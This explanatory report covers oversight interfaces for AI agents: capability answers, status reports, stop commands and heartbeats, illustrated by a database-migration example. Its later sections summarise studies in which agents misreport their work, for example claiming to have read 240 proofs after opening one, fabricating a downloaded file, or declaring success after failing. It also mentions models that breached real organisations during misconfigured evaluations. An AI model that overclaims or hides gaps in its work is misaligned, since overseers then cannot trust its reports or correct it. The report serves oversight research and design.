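At 14:05 on 7 October, the engineer asks what the agent can do to the customer records. A complete answer might look like this.

| Question | Answer | Source | Checked | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to insert records | Yes, in the new database | Harness permission rules | 14:05 | 18:00, or when the rules change |
| Authority to delete records | No, but the harness does not enforce this | Instructions in the prompt | 14:05 | When the instructions change |
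| Reach: insert and delete rows | Both, in the new database | Database's list of rights, and a delete command that matched no row | 14:04 | 16:00, when the credential expires |
| Reach: subagents | Two running, with the same credential | Harness process list | 14:05 | 14:06 |
| Reach: other credentials | None found in the workspace; rest of the machine unknown | File scan | 13:50 | 14:20, or when a new file arrives |
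| Reach: install software | Yes, from one public source | Network rules, and a trial installation in a copy of the workspace | 13:50 | When the network rules change |
| Competence at copying a batch | 198 of 200 correct | Trials on a copy of the database | 2 October | When the model, harness or database layout changes |
| Competence at restoring deleted records | 11 of 20 correct | Trials on a copy of the database | 2 October | When the model, harness or database layout changes |
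| Model's estimate of finishing without an error | 0.95 | Self-report | 14:05 | At the next failed call |

Comparing rows provides some of the most useful information. The agent doesn't have permission to delete records, but its credential allows deletion and the harness wouldn't stop it. The permission to insert records lasts until 18:00, but the credential expires at 16:00, so a three-hour migration that starts now will fail partway through unless someone renews the credential.

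The model's estimate of 0.95 is also far above the 0.37 that the trials imply for 100 batches. The higher estimate might be justified, for instance if the model will check and repeat failed batches, and the engineer could ask about this. Without such a justification, the trial results are the better guide. The trials are weaker evidence on restoring records, because with only 20 attempts the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 74%.

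An interface should show that the answer about other credentials is partly unknown. If the row read "none found", the engineer might assume that someone had searched the whole machine.

An operator may not have time to read nine rows in an emergency, so the interface could put the urgent part in a line at the top, such as "Can delete records in the new database, although forbidden to. Credential expires at 16:00." The table would stay below it.

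### When an answer goes out of date

Some events should trigger a new check at once:

- someone renews, narrows or revokes a credential, or it expires (reach);
- the agent gains a tool, installs a package or starts a subagent (reach);
- the overseer changes the task, or the agent receives further permissions (authority);
- the company updates the model, the harness or the database layout (competence and reach);
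- the agent resumes after a pause, or moves from a test system to a live one (all three).

Permissions can grow during a normal run. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, a client can start with the minimum permissions for basic use and request more as the work requires. A capability answer from the start of the run would not include permissions added later.

Other changes happen without anyone telling the overseer, so each item also needs an expiry time. In the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), every tool list has a lifetime in milliseconds, ttlMs. A list is fresh while now < t_received + ttlMs, where t_received is when the client received it. One example uses five minutes. The lifetime is only a hint, and the server may change its tools sooner.

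A server can also send a change notice, which cancels the stored list immediately, but only subscribed clients receive it. The July 2026 version no longer redelivers messages lost in a broken connection, so a harness that reconnects should fetch the list again. Some clients have ignored the notices. A user of the coding tool Cursor reported in *MCP*, a feature request on the tool's forum, that the command-line version did not pick up new tools until the user restarted the session.

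The protocol also lets a client use an expired list when it can't get a new one, such as when the server is down. An overseer is likely to be looking at the interface during such a failure, so the interface should always show when the harness last obtained the list. The official Python toolkit, described in the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, sets a lifetime of zero unless the developer chooses another, which makes every list immediately stale. Agent Cards rely on ordinary web caching, and if the publisher sets no lifetime, A2A's guidance lets the client choose a reasonable default.

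A designer can estimate when an answer should expire. If changes occur at random at an average rate λ, the chance that an answer is out of date after time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Suppose the agent's permissions change once in every ten hours of running, on average, and the engineer will accept a 1% chance of acting on an out-of-date answer. The answer should then expire after about six minutes. The harness should check again before any irreversible action, even if the last answer has not expired.

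The documentation of the Model Context Protocol's Python toolkit warns that a client with an open stream of updates can keep receiving them after its token expires, because the server does not recheck access for each event. The server's developer has to close the connection. An engineer who revokes a credential should therefore confirm that existing connections have also closed.

### When the configured boundary is wrong

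Even an up-to-date answer can be wrong if it comes from a configuration file, because the file describes the agent's intended limits, which may differ from its actual ones. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations.

 

The actual boundary in those evaluations differed from the intended one. A capability answer based on the intended settings would presumably have listed those organisations as out of reach.

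A more capable agent may find and use a gap in its boundary that a weaker one might never notice. A company that upgrades the model should test the boundary again, even if the configuration hasn't changed.

The same kind of error could easily occur in the migration. Suppose the engineer rehearses the job on a copy of the new database, but the address in the agent's settings points to the live one. The permission rules, the credential and the tool list could all look correct. The engineer can check by having the agent's tool write one clearly labelled test row, then looking for it in both databases through a separate login. If the row is in the live database, the engineer only has to remove that row, rather than 10,000.

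## What a status report should contain and when it should be sent

Once the migration is running, the engineer needs to know what the agent is doing as well as what it could do. Every field in a status report should help the engineer decide whether to let the agent continue, pause it, stop it, redirect it or undo its work, without reading the whole log.

### The fields, and who can fill them

The first field is the agent's state, such as working, waiting for a person, paused, stopping or stopped. An overseer who reads only this field can tell whether the agent can still change anything.

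The current goal and step show whether the agent is still doing the right task, and can also reveal that a redirection failed. If the engineer has told the agent not to move closed accounts but the report still gives the goal as "move all records", the instruction hasn't taken effect.

A status report needs separate entries for finished actions and their effects, because a call can succeed without having the intended effect, or can have unintended ones. Copying a batch might add 100 rows to the new database and also trigger a welcome email to each customer, if the database is configured to send one. The engineer needs the actions to understand what happened and the effects to know what to repair.

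An action in flight has started but hasn't returned a result. A queued action will start later, possibly in a system the agent doesn't run. An overseer about to stop the agent should look at these first, since either may still change something after the agent has halted.

For each finished action, the report should list how to undo it and the deadline for doing so. The engineer can easily delete copied rows while nobody is using the new database, but not after customers have started editing them. Sato's draft on human escalation requires a yes-or-no reversibility mark on each option presented to a person. This mark is a useful minimum, but it leaves out the deadline.

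The status report should list each active subagent and its task, because halting the lead agent may leave subagents running. It should also give the time, money and computing used so far, and what remains of each. In one of Sato's examples, an agent must research a subject, write a report and email it to clients. Its remaining budget is 45,000 tokens (the units of text by which providers usually charge for a model), and the whole job needs 95,000. The agent can finish the research for 40,000, but writing the report would take 60,000. The person can settle for the research, pay for more tokens, or wait for the budget to reset. A status report that gave only "47% of budget remaining" would not have shown where the agent could sensibly stop.

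The report should list known problems and uncertainty, including errors, retries, skipped checks and guesses. If the model has guessed that a blank phone number means "no phone", the engineer may want to correct the guess before the model applies it to thousands of records. The report should distinguish "none known" from a field that nobody filled in.

A status report should name whoever holds control. This prevents two people from each assuming that the other is in charge, and an engineer who has taken over from writing to the database while the agent is still writing to it.

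A status report should state when each fact in it was observed. A report sent at 15:57 may contain a row count from 15:20, and a single time at the top would not show that the count is 37 minutes old.

| Field | What the harness can supply | What only the model can supply |
|---|---|---|
| State | Running, waiting, paused or stopped | Whether it considers itself stuck |
| Goal and step | The instructions given, and the latest call | Its reading of the instructions, and the purpose of the step |
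| Finished actions | Every call and its result | What it meant each call to achieve |
| Effects | Only what it can check in the system that changed | Effects it expected |
| In flight or queued | Calls without a result, and jobs placed through known tools | Steps it plans but has not requested |
| What can be undone | Backups, lists of changed rows, reversal commands | Complications it has noticed |
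| Active subagents | Number, identity and permissions | Why it divided the work as it did |
| Resources | Time, money and tokens used | Its estimate of what the rest will need |
| Problems and uncertainty | Errors, retries and timeouts | Guesses, doubts and skipped checks |
| Who holds control | All of it | Nothing |
| Time of observation | All of it | Nothing |

Everything in the right-hand column is a self-report. The harness can send the middle column while the model is busy or stuck, so a report should never wait for the model's turn. The harness can send it immediately with the model's most recent entries, each marked with the time it was written.

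### Task states in two protocols

Two of the protocols described earlier already define states for work in progress. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that in A2A, where one agent does a task for another, a task is in one of nine states. Four are final: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. The others are submitted, working, input required, authorisation required and unspecified, which Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines as an unknown or indeterminate state. The unspecified state is valuable to an overseer because software without it may have to display a guess.

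The Model Context Protocol added tasks as an experiment in November 2025, and they are now an optional extension. When an agent calls a slow tool, the server may return a task number instead of a result. The client then queries that task until it ends. The protocol's *Tasks* lists five states that a reply can report: working, input required, completed, failed or cancelled. Each reply also gives the time of the last update, a suggested interval between queries, and sometimes a free-text progress message.

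A task's state is "completed" even if the tool returned an error, while "failed" refers only to errors in the protocol's own messages. Suppose the server runs the migration script as a task, and the script halts because the disk is full. If the server returns this as a tool error, the task's state is "completed". An interface that shows every completed task in green would mark this failure as a success, so it also has to check the result.

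A task may be marked "completed", with no error, even though the work was done badly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, treats protocol specifications as good evidence of what a message means but poor evidence of how reliably the work gets done. In A2A, the agent doing the work also sets the task's state, so "completed" may only mean that the agent judged its own work complete.

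Neither protocol has a state for "paused" or "stopping". If the engineer pauses the migration, the nearest standard labels are "working", which is wrong, and "input required", which doesn't show that the pause was deliberate. A designer of an override interface will have to add both missing states.

### The pending state and the limitation notice

In Sato's draft, when work must wait for a person, a controller outside the agent puts the session into a pending state and sends a request to the first person on an ordered list. Until someone decides, the controller refuses every call that would change the object it controls, whatever permissions the agent has.

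Queries still work during the freeze. The agent or its overseer can read the object's current state, the event log, the actions that policy would permit, and the status of the escalation, including who has received the request and how long they have left to respond. This is a good model for any pause, since the overseer needs information most while deciding whether to let the agent resume. The freeze applies only to new calls, so the controller cannot stop an email that an outside mail service has already accepted.

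The draft also defines a capability-limitation notice. The controller must send it before the agent proceeds if the agent declares that the task is outside its competence, marks its reasoning as outside the range of situations it can handle reliably, or states a confidence below a floor set by the operator. The notice gives the type of limitation, a plain-language description, the agent's confidence and the floor. It may also include the agent's recommendation.

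All three conditions depend on what the agent declares about itself, so an overconfident agent will not set off the notice. Sato partly allows for this by requiring some of the draft's other triggers, such as an exhausted budget, to work without any declaration of doubt. The controller also logs a discrepancy when one of its own triggers fires although the agent expressed no uncertainty. A pattern of such entries would suggest that the agent's confidence figures are unreliable.

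The notice also fires only once per session for each type of limitation, and the controller adds later cases to the existing record. Suppose the floor is 0.7 and the migration agent reports 0.65 at 14:30. The engineer gets a notice, but doesn't get another if the figure drops to 0.2 an hour later. The regular status report should therefore include the latest figure.

### What a trace records

A designer might try to build status reports from OpenTelemetry traces. A trace consists of spans, each covering one operation from start to end. Wu and colleagues describe the agent's whole run as the root span, with each reasoning step, model call, tool call and delegation to another agent as a span beneath it. Standard tags record details such as the model's name and the number of tokens it read and wrote. A fuller log of actions and decisions is available only if the operator switches it on.

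Such a trace can supply the finished actions, the division of work among subagents and much of the resource use. It is less useful for showing what the agent is doing now or will do next. OpenTelemetry's standard software exports a span when the operation ends, so a tool call that has been running for ten minutes may not appear yet, though the overseer most needs to know about that call. The harness therefore has to keep its own list of open calls.

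A trace also has no standard entry for whether an action can be undone, or for what happened in the other system afterwards. If the migration agent scheduled an email at 14:20, the trace would show a successful call to the mail service that lasted a fraction of a second, but not that the email is due to go out at 18:00. Given these gaps, and the earlier ones in approvals and confidence, a trace is a useful source for status reports but a poor substitute for them.

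### Received, acknowledged and in effect

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then stuck open. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that a light in the control room had misled the operators. The light correctly showed that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. The control room had an indication of the command but no direct indication of the valve's position. The operators could see a high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve, but they discounted it because they believed the valve had been leaking for some time. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes while the reactor lost cooling water.

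A stop button for an agent can mislead its user in the same way. Three events follow the command, and the interface should show a separate time for each:

- received: the harness has the command;
- acknowledged: the overseer has a reply that the harness is acting on it;
- in effect: nothing the agent started can cause further changes.

Evidence for the third has to come from the systems where the agent acted. In the migration, the evidence is a database with no open transactions under the agent's credential, a process list with no subagents, and outside services with no jobs waiting.

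Existing protocols often guarantee only an acknowledgement of a stop request. Under the Model Context Protocol's task extension, a server must acknowledge a request to cancel but need not stop the work. The task may remain "working" afterwards and may even end as "completed". The client may delete all its information about the task as soon as it sends the request. That is reasonable for a program that no longer needs the result, but an override interface should keep the task ID and keep checking its status until the task ends.

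A status that sounds final may not mean the work has stopped, either. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that supports A2A, warns that the returned status "canceled" acknowledges an intention to cancel and doesn't prove that an active worker has stopped. A2A treats "canceled" as a final state, so an overseer who knew only the protocol would probably conclude that the work had ended.

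*Cancel task*, from the defence technology company Anduril, immediately ends a task that no agent has received yet. Otherwise the request goes to the agent, which decides whether it can comply and must tell the overseer either that the task has ended or why it can't cancel. *Cancel task* isn't an emergency stop, because the agent may refuse it.

In Sato's draft, the controller may send an acceptance of an order to terminate only after it has revoked the session's authorisation and, if no other session is working on the same mission, begun to revoke the mission's remaining authorisations. Some of those remaining authorisations may therefore still be active when the controller sends the acceptance, and revoking an authorisation doesn't recall work already handed to someone else.

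The best precedent for reporting the effect comes from driverless vehicles in factories and warehouses. VDA 5050 is a German industry standard for communication between these vehicles and the software that directs them. In version 2, an order to cancel is an action with its own reported status. The status stays at "running" while the vehicle stops moving and its other actions end, including any that it can't interrupt, and changes to "finished" only when everything has stopped. An agent's harness could report a stop command in the same way, so that the engineer would never see "stopped" while a batch was still open.

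### Polling, events and heartbeats

An overseer's software can poll, or request the status at intervals. If it polls every 60 seconds, it detects a change 30 seconds late on average and 60 at worst. A lost message does little harm, because the next response replaces it. Polling also works after a crash, as long as the software has saved the task numbers. But polling many agents often enough to catch emergencies creates a lot of traffic, and a Model Context Protocol server may limit clients that poll at shorter intervals than the suggested one.

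A new reply may also contain an old status. A2A attaches to each status the time it was recorded, and the interface should display that time beside the time of the query. At Three Mile Island, the alarm printer fell more than two and a half hours behind events, so even its newest entries were out of date.

In event-driven reporting, the harness sends a message when something changes. Both protocols support this through subscriptions. Each notice about a Model Context Protocol task contains the whole current state, so a later notice makes up for a missing one. For the migration, the events worth reporting would include an error, a question for the engineer, a new subagent, a change in permissions, arrival at a safe stopping point, an irreversible action about to start, and each stage of a stop. The weakness is that an agent with nothing new to report looks the same as one that has lost its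 connection.

A heartbeat is a short message sent at regular intervals whether or not anything has changed. If the harness sends one every 10 seconds and the interface raises an alarm after three in a row go missing, the interface will detect a dead connection within 20 to 30 seconds. If the network loses 1% of heartbeats at random, the chance of losing a given three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. At 8,640 heartbeats a day, that gives one false alarm about every 116 days. An alarm after a single missing heartbeat would be 20 seconds faster but would give about 86 false alarms a day. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the designer should measure the losses before choosing how many missing heartbeats trigger the alarm.

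A heartbeat from the harness shows that the harness is running, but the agent may still be stuck. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people who were new to agents use two commercial ones, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Fourteen met at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent. Operator generally froze when this happened and showed no error message. One participant did not realise it was failing, and others blamed their own computer's settings. A heartbeat should therefore also include the time of the last completed call and the time of the last measurable progress, such as the last batch copied. Progress needs its own timestamp because an agent stuck in a loop may complete a call every few seconds without copying anything.

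Under VDA 5050, a vehicle sends its full state whenever something relevant changes, and at least every 30 seconds. The message includes the vehicle's current order, the status of each action, its battery charge, its errors, whether it is driving or paused, and whether it is in automatic or manual mode. These correspond closely to the fields above. The vehicle also leaves a "connection broken" message in advance with the server that relays its traffic. The server publishes this message if the link fails, because the vehicle can then no longer report the failure itself.

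When an agent stops reporting, the interface should show its state as unknown, because silence doesn't show that the agent is still working, much less that it has stopped. The interface should replace the displayed state with a message such as "No contact since 15:41:10. Last known state: copying." Similarly, after a Model Context Protocol task's lifetime runs out, the server may mark the task failed and delete its record, but neither step proves that the underlying work has ended.

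The designer must also decide in advance what the agent may do while nobody can reach it. For the migration, a sensible rule would let the agent finish its open batches and then wait, while the harness blocks irreversible calls until contact resumes.

The overseer may also fail to respond. Sato's draft gives each person on the list at least 60 seconds to answer. The request then normally passes to the next person, and if nobody answers, the default is to suspend the work. An operator can choose automatic approval for some triggers, but never for actions it has classed as high-value. The controller also moves on immediately if the request can't be delivered. It counts a request as delivered only when the channel acknowledges it. The time limit still matters because a phone can acknowledge a request that nobody has seen.

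### The migration before and after a stop

At 15:57:50, the migration has been running for almost two hours. The engineer has renewed the agent's credential, which would have expired at 16:00. An odd error then appears, and the engineer sends a stop command at 15:58:00. The harness acknowledges the command after 1 second, and the command takes effect in the database after 30 seconds.

| Field | Before the stop | After the stop |
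|---|---|---|
| Summary | Copying. An email to all customers is due at 18:00. | Database writes have stopped. **The email will still go out at 18:00 unless someone cancels it.** |
| State | Working | Stopped, with one outside job pending |
| Goal and step | Move 10,000 records; copying batches 63 and 64 | Goal unfinished; no current step |
| Finished actions | 62 batches, or 6,200 records, reported copied | The same |
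| Effects | Rows in the new database not yet counted | Not yet counted |
| In flight | Two batches, one per subagent | None; the database cancelled both by 15:58:30 |
| Queued | One email job, held by the mail service | The same job, still queued |
| What can be undone | Copied rows, until customers start using the new database at 20:00; the email, until 18:00 | The same |
| Active subagents | Two | None, according to the process list |
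| Resources | 1 hour 52 minutes used; credential valid until 18:00 | The same; the credential still works |
| Problems and uncertainty | Three timeouts, all retried; one unexplained error; model unsure about blank phone numbers (written 15:56:20) | The same, all unresolved |
| Who holds control | Agent acting; engineer may interrupt | Engineer; the agent cannot resume alone |
| Stop command | None | Received 15:58:00, acknowledged 15:58:01, in effect for the database 15:58:30, not in effect for the email |
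| Observed | 15:57:50, unless marked | 15:58:35, unless marked |

The interval between acknowledgement and effect could cause trouble. If the engineer took the acknowledgement as proof that the copying had stopped and started deleting the copied rows at 15:58:05, one of the open batches might still finish and add another 100 rows that the deletion would miss. During those 29 seconds, the state should read "stopping", and the interface should advise against repairs.

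The email is more serious because it tells all 10,000 customers that their accounts have moved, when by the agent's count 3,800 have not. The harness can list the email job because the agent scheduled it through a mail tool that returned a job number. If the agent had scheduled it from inside a script, the harness might have logged only that the script ran. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring agents to schedule outside work through tools that return job numbers.

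Both reports use the words "reported copied" because the figure is still a self-report.

### One overseer and many agents

A full report is manageable for one migration. Suppose instead that one engineer watches 40 agents, each agent sends a report every five minutes, and each report takes 30 seconds to read. The engineer would receive 480 reports an hour, which would take four hours to read. If each agent reports only exceptions, one every two hours, and each exception takes two minutes to handle, the engineer is busy for 40 minutes of every hour.

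Even this may be close to the limit. *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) describes an experiment in which operators redirected simulated missiles in flight. Their performance fell significantly once they were busy more than about 70% of the time, though this figure is only a rough guide for supervising software agents, which is a different job. Exceptions can also arrive in bursts that an average doesn't show. If all 40 agents use the same database and it fails, 40 exceptions arrive together, and handling them one by one would take 80 minutes. The interface should group them into a single problem with the 40 agents listed under it. In the first minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, more than 100 alarms went off, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

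More information can help people make better decisions. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people directed several unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent that recommended plans. The agent's top recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions. People chose better when the display also gave the agent's reasoning, and better still when it added the agent's projections and uncertainty. Their workload and response times did not rise.

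*The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found a limit to the benefit of showing people an agent's reasoning. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while an agent suggested route changes, about a third of them wrong. People who saw the agent's reasons were better at rejecting bad suggestions than people who saw none. A third group, which saw more detail about the reasoning, did worse and deferred to the agent more often.

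Both experiments used simulated military tasks and agents whose explanations the researchers had designed, so they don't establish how much information a person supervising language-model agents should see. Together they suggest that information helps when it is relevant to the decision, but that adding more can undo the benefit. In Shome and colleagues' study, some participants preferred only the final result, and others wanted progress updates so that they could supervise. Both groups found the logs hard to read because the important milestones looked the same as everything else. Each participant used one agent at a time, and this problem would presumably be worse with forty agents.

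A reasonable display for many agents therefore starts with a short list of those that need a decision, ordered by how soon the chance to act will expire. The migration's email would rank by its 18:00 deadline. The full fields are one click away, and each agent that is working normally gets a single line showing when it last made progress. If another model writes the summaries, the overseer should be able to open the original text, since a summary can omit a crucial detail. Sato's draft goes further and forbids anyone relaying an escalation request from summarising it.

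Too many requests for approval can also wear out an overseer who has enough time for them. In another of Sato's examples, a procurement agent sends 47 requests in 90 minutes. At the approver's initial pace of 45 seconds each, these would take only 35 minutes, but after the fortieth approval the approver is spending less than 3 seconds on each. The draft would have the controller detect the change and stop accepting that person's approvals during a required rest, 30 minutes by default. The draft offers no data showing that its proposed thresholds distinguish tired people from fast ones. A rest also delays the agent's work unless somebody else can take over the queue. It would be better to send fewer requests, for example by asking the approver to set a spending limit once instead of approving 47 purchases.

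## How often agents misreport their work

A self-report, such as the migration agent's count of 6,200 copied records, can be false or incomplete. An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. An omission is a true report that does not mention a gap in the work. If 3,800 records were still in the old database, "all records copied" would be an overclaim, and "I ran the migration and checked the new tables" would be an omission.

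### Reviews that left files unread

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents report on long, tedious work that they could have finished. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks. In each, an agent reviews a set of files, writes a one-page brief and states how it scoped the review. The researchers planted a few serious defects in the files.

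| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Security review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Decision on whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Check of a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Sprint plan from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

All the tools worked, and the prompts did not pressure the agent to finish or to deceive. Each set of files fit in the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) of every proprietary model tested.

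Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line programs, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

A program measured coverage from the tool calls. It counted a file as touched if a tool result had shown the agent, or one of its subagents, at least one line unique to that file. When a run left any files untouched, another language model compared the agent's report with a list of those files and classed the report as an overclaim, an omission or an admission.

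Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%.

| Report after an incomplete review | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaim | 409 | 52.8% |
| Omission | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admission | 152 | 19.6% |

Overclaims and omissions made 80.4% of these reports misleading, with rates ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. All 36 of Opus 5's misleading reports were overclaims, while 54 of Grok-4.6's 62 were omissions.

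In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but it didn't mention that it had not opened 85 of them. The agents could always have reported their work honestly. Opus 5 read 74 proofs line by line, reported that number, and called the unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

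Runs that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by runs that touched every file. The misses came mostly from unread lines, not from the false claims. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Runs that admitted a gap missed more, 76.8%, but they warned the user to look further. The tasks also differed in difficulty, so the 1.8-fold difference partly reflects which tasks produced which kind of report.

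### The effect of subagents

Smyth and colleagues ran a separate experiment with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They required the agent to use subagents in 600 runs and prohibited it from using them in another 600.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
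| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Agents with subagents were more likely to finish the review, so they misled users less often overall. But when they didn't finish, they were also less likely to mention it. This second change came from the Claude models, since the GPT models misled users in more than 90% of incomplete reviews with or without subagents. If the same holds for migrations, the engineer's two subagents would make the agent more likely to move every record, but less likely to mention any records that didn't move.

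### Reports from real coding sessions

Agents may behave differently when a developer is working with them. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers had agreed to log publicly. They drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which gave 435 work reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the record of the work before it, and a second checked the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that was false or went beyond what the record supported, in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those.

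To find out what kinds of errors agents make, Yang and colleagues used a different set of 339 claims that users had challenged, after which the agent conceded the problem. They sorted the claims into four categories and eleven subtypes. Some claims fit more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | Completeness; conditions handled; intermediate result taken as proof | Agent sends finished changes to the wrong repository and reports "Done" |
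| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Quantities; actions taken; outcomes of checks | Agent adds four to-do files to an existing six and reports a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Unsupported causes; incorrect rules | Agent presents one possible cause of silent audio as established |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong source; wrong object; wrong version | Agent places a fix in a set of changes that had been final for an hour before the fix existed |

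Many of these reports described real work but overstated the results. One agent tested a plugin using a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt.

After a challenge, fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at 3 turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. The time includes repairs to the work as well as corrections to the report, but excludes the user's reading and thinking. These figures cover only the errors that users noticed. Errors discovered later, such as records found missing a month after a migration, would probably take longer to fix.

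Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined a larger set of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Of the 16,118 episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, making it the third most common problem, after failing to follow instructions and misreading the developer's intentions. In one episode, a developer asked the agent to check item by item that a task was complete. The agent reported that all 10 items were in place, but the developer then hit an error because the database lacked a column.

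Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user turn fell, while the share that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose. False reports could still have become less common per turn. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 6 per 100 turns and the share rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would fall from 2 to 1.5 per 100 turns. The rise in the share was not statistically significant within code-editor sessions or within command-line sessions. Self-reporting problems make up a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions, which were more common later in the period, so that shift may account for some of the rise.

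### Tasks that fail

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents report when they can't complete a task as requested. The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks that they had deliberately made impossible. In some, the tool for reading a file was broken. In others, the file didn't contain the answer, or the agent was asked to download a file that didn't exist or that it had no way to download. The researchers counted an agent as honest if it reported the problem or disclosed that its answer was a guess.

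When the reading tool was broken, agents did not report the failure in 27.5% (GPT-4.1) to 97.5% (Kimi K2) of tasks. In another set of tasks, an unreadable file sat beside a readable one with a similar name. GLM-4.5 used the wrong file without disclosing it in 90% of these tasks. Some agents that could not download a document wrote a fake one and presented it as the download.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim success after failing, using existing tests in which a program checks whether the agent achieved the right result. On one of these tests, tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. In 616 of those failures (35.6%), the agent's closing message claimed success. Advani identified these "false successes" by searching for phrases such as "has been processed". Human labels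 agreed with this method in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

False success made up almost half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system. This check may have reduced false reports of success, but these results can't establish that, because telecom is only one setting, with 15 false successes, and it differs from the other two in other ways.

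Advani found a much higher rate of misreporting on AppWorld, where agents do tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping. Among 1,879 failed runs in which the agent explicitly recorded success or failure, it recorded success in 75.8%. This figure excludes agent designs that always recorded success, and the models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

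| Study | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% | Incomplete file reviews |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% | Sampled reports, if at least one claim is false or unsupported |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% | Episodes in which a developer objected |
| Guo and colleagues | 27.5% to 97.5% | Tasks with a broken reading tool, by model |
| Advani | 35.6% | Failed customer-service runs |

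The studies' rates use different denominators. Advani's 616 false successes were 35.6% of failures but 6.2% of all runs. The studies also differ in what they count as misreporting. Yang and colleagues count a long report against the agent if it contains one unsupported sentence, whereas Advani counts only false claims that an action succeeded.

An overseer who receives a report of success also needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. The published counts allow a rough estimate. In OverclaimBench, agents touched every file in 366 runs and produced misleading reports in 622. If none of the 366 disclosed a gap, 63% of the reports without a disclosed gap came from incomplete reviews. In tau2-bench, agents succeeded 8,146 times. If they claimed success each time, about 7% of all claims of success were false. The two percentages differ mostly because agents fail at the two kinds of task at different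 rates. The engineer would need to know how often migrations fail before using either number.

The ranking of models also depends on the test. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports in OverclaimBench, but *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that it had the highest rate of deceptive behaviour among nine models on long tasks without added pressure, at 58.29%. GPT-5.6-sol had the lowest rate on those tasks, at 1.5%, but misled in about 95% of its incomplete OverclaimBench reviews.

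### How good the evidence is

OverclaimBench uses a lenient definition of a touched file, which only requires the agent to read one line. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. Under a stricter definition, more reviews would have counted as incomplete, and probably more reports as misleading. The test is also strict in one way, because a review counts as incomplete if the agent skips even one file out of 519.

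It's debatable whether the user needed the agent to open every file, since a good security reviewer might search for risky patterns and read only the files that matter. This partly excuses the omissions, because a reader may not take "reviewed the service" to mean that the agent opened every file. However, the prompt asked for the scope of the review, so leaving out a large gap was still a poor answer. It doesn't excuse the overclaims. If an agent reports reading 240 proofs after opening one, the report is false whether or not the user needed all 240. The 52.8% is therefore a safer figure than the 80.4%. The objection doesn't apply to the migration, because the company needs every record.

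Smyth and colleagues also made their tasks demanding, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore shouldn't be applied to short or easy jobs.

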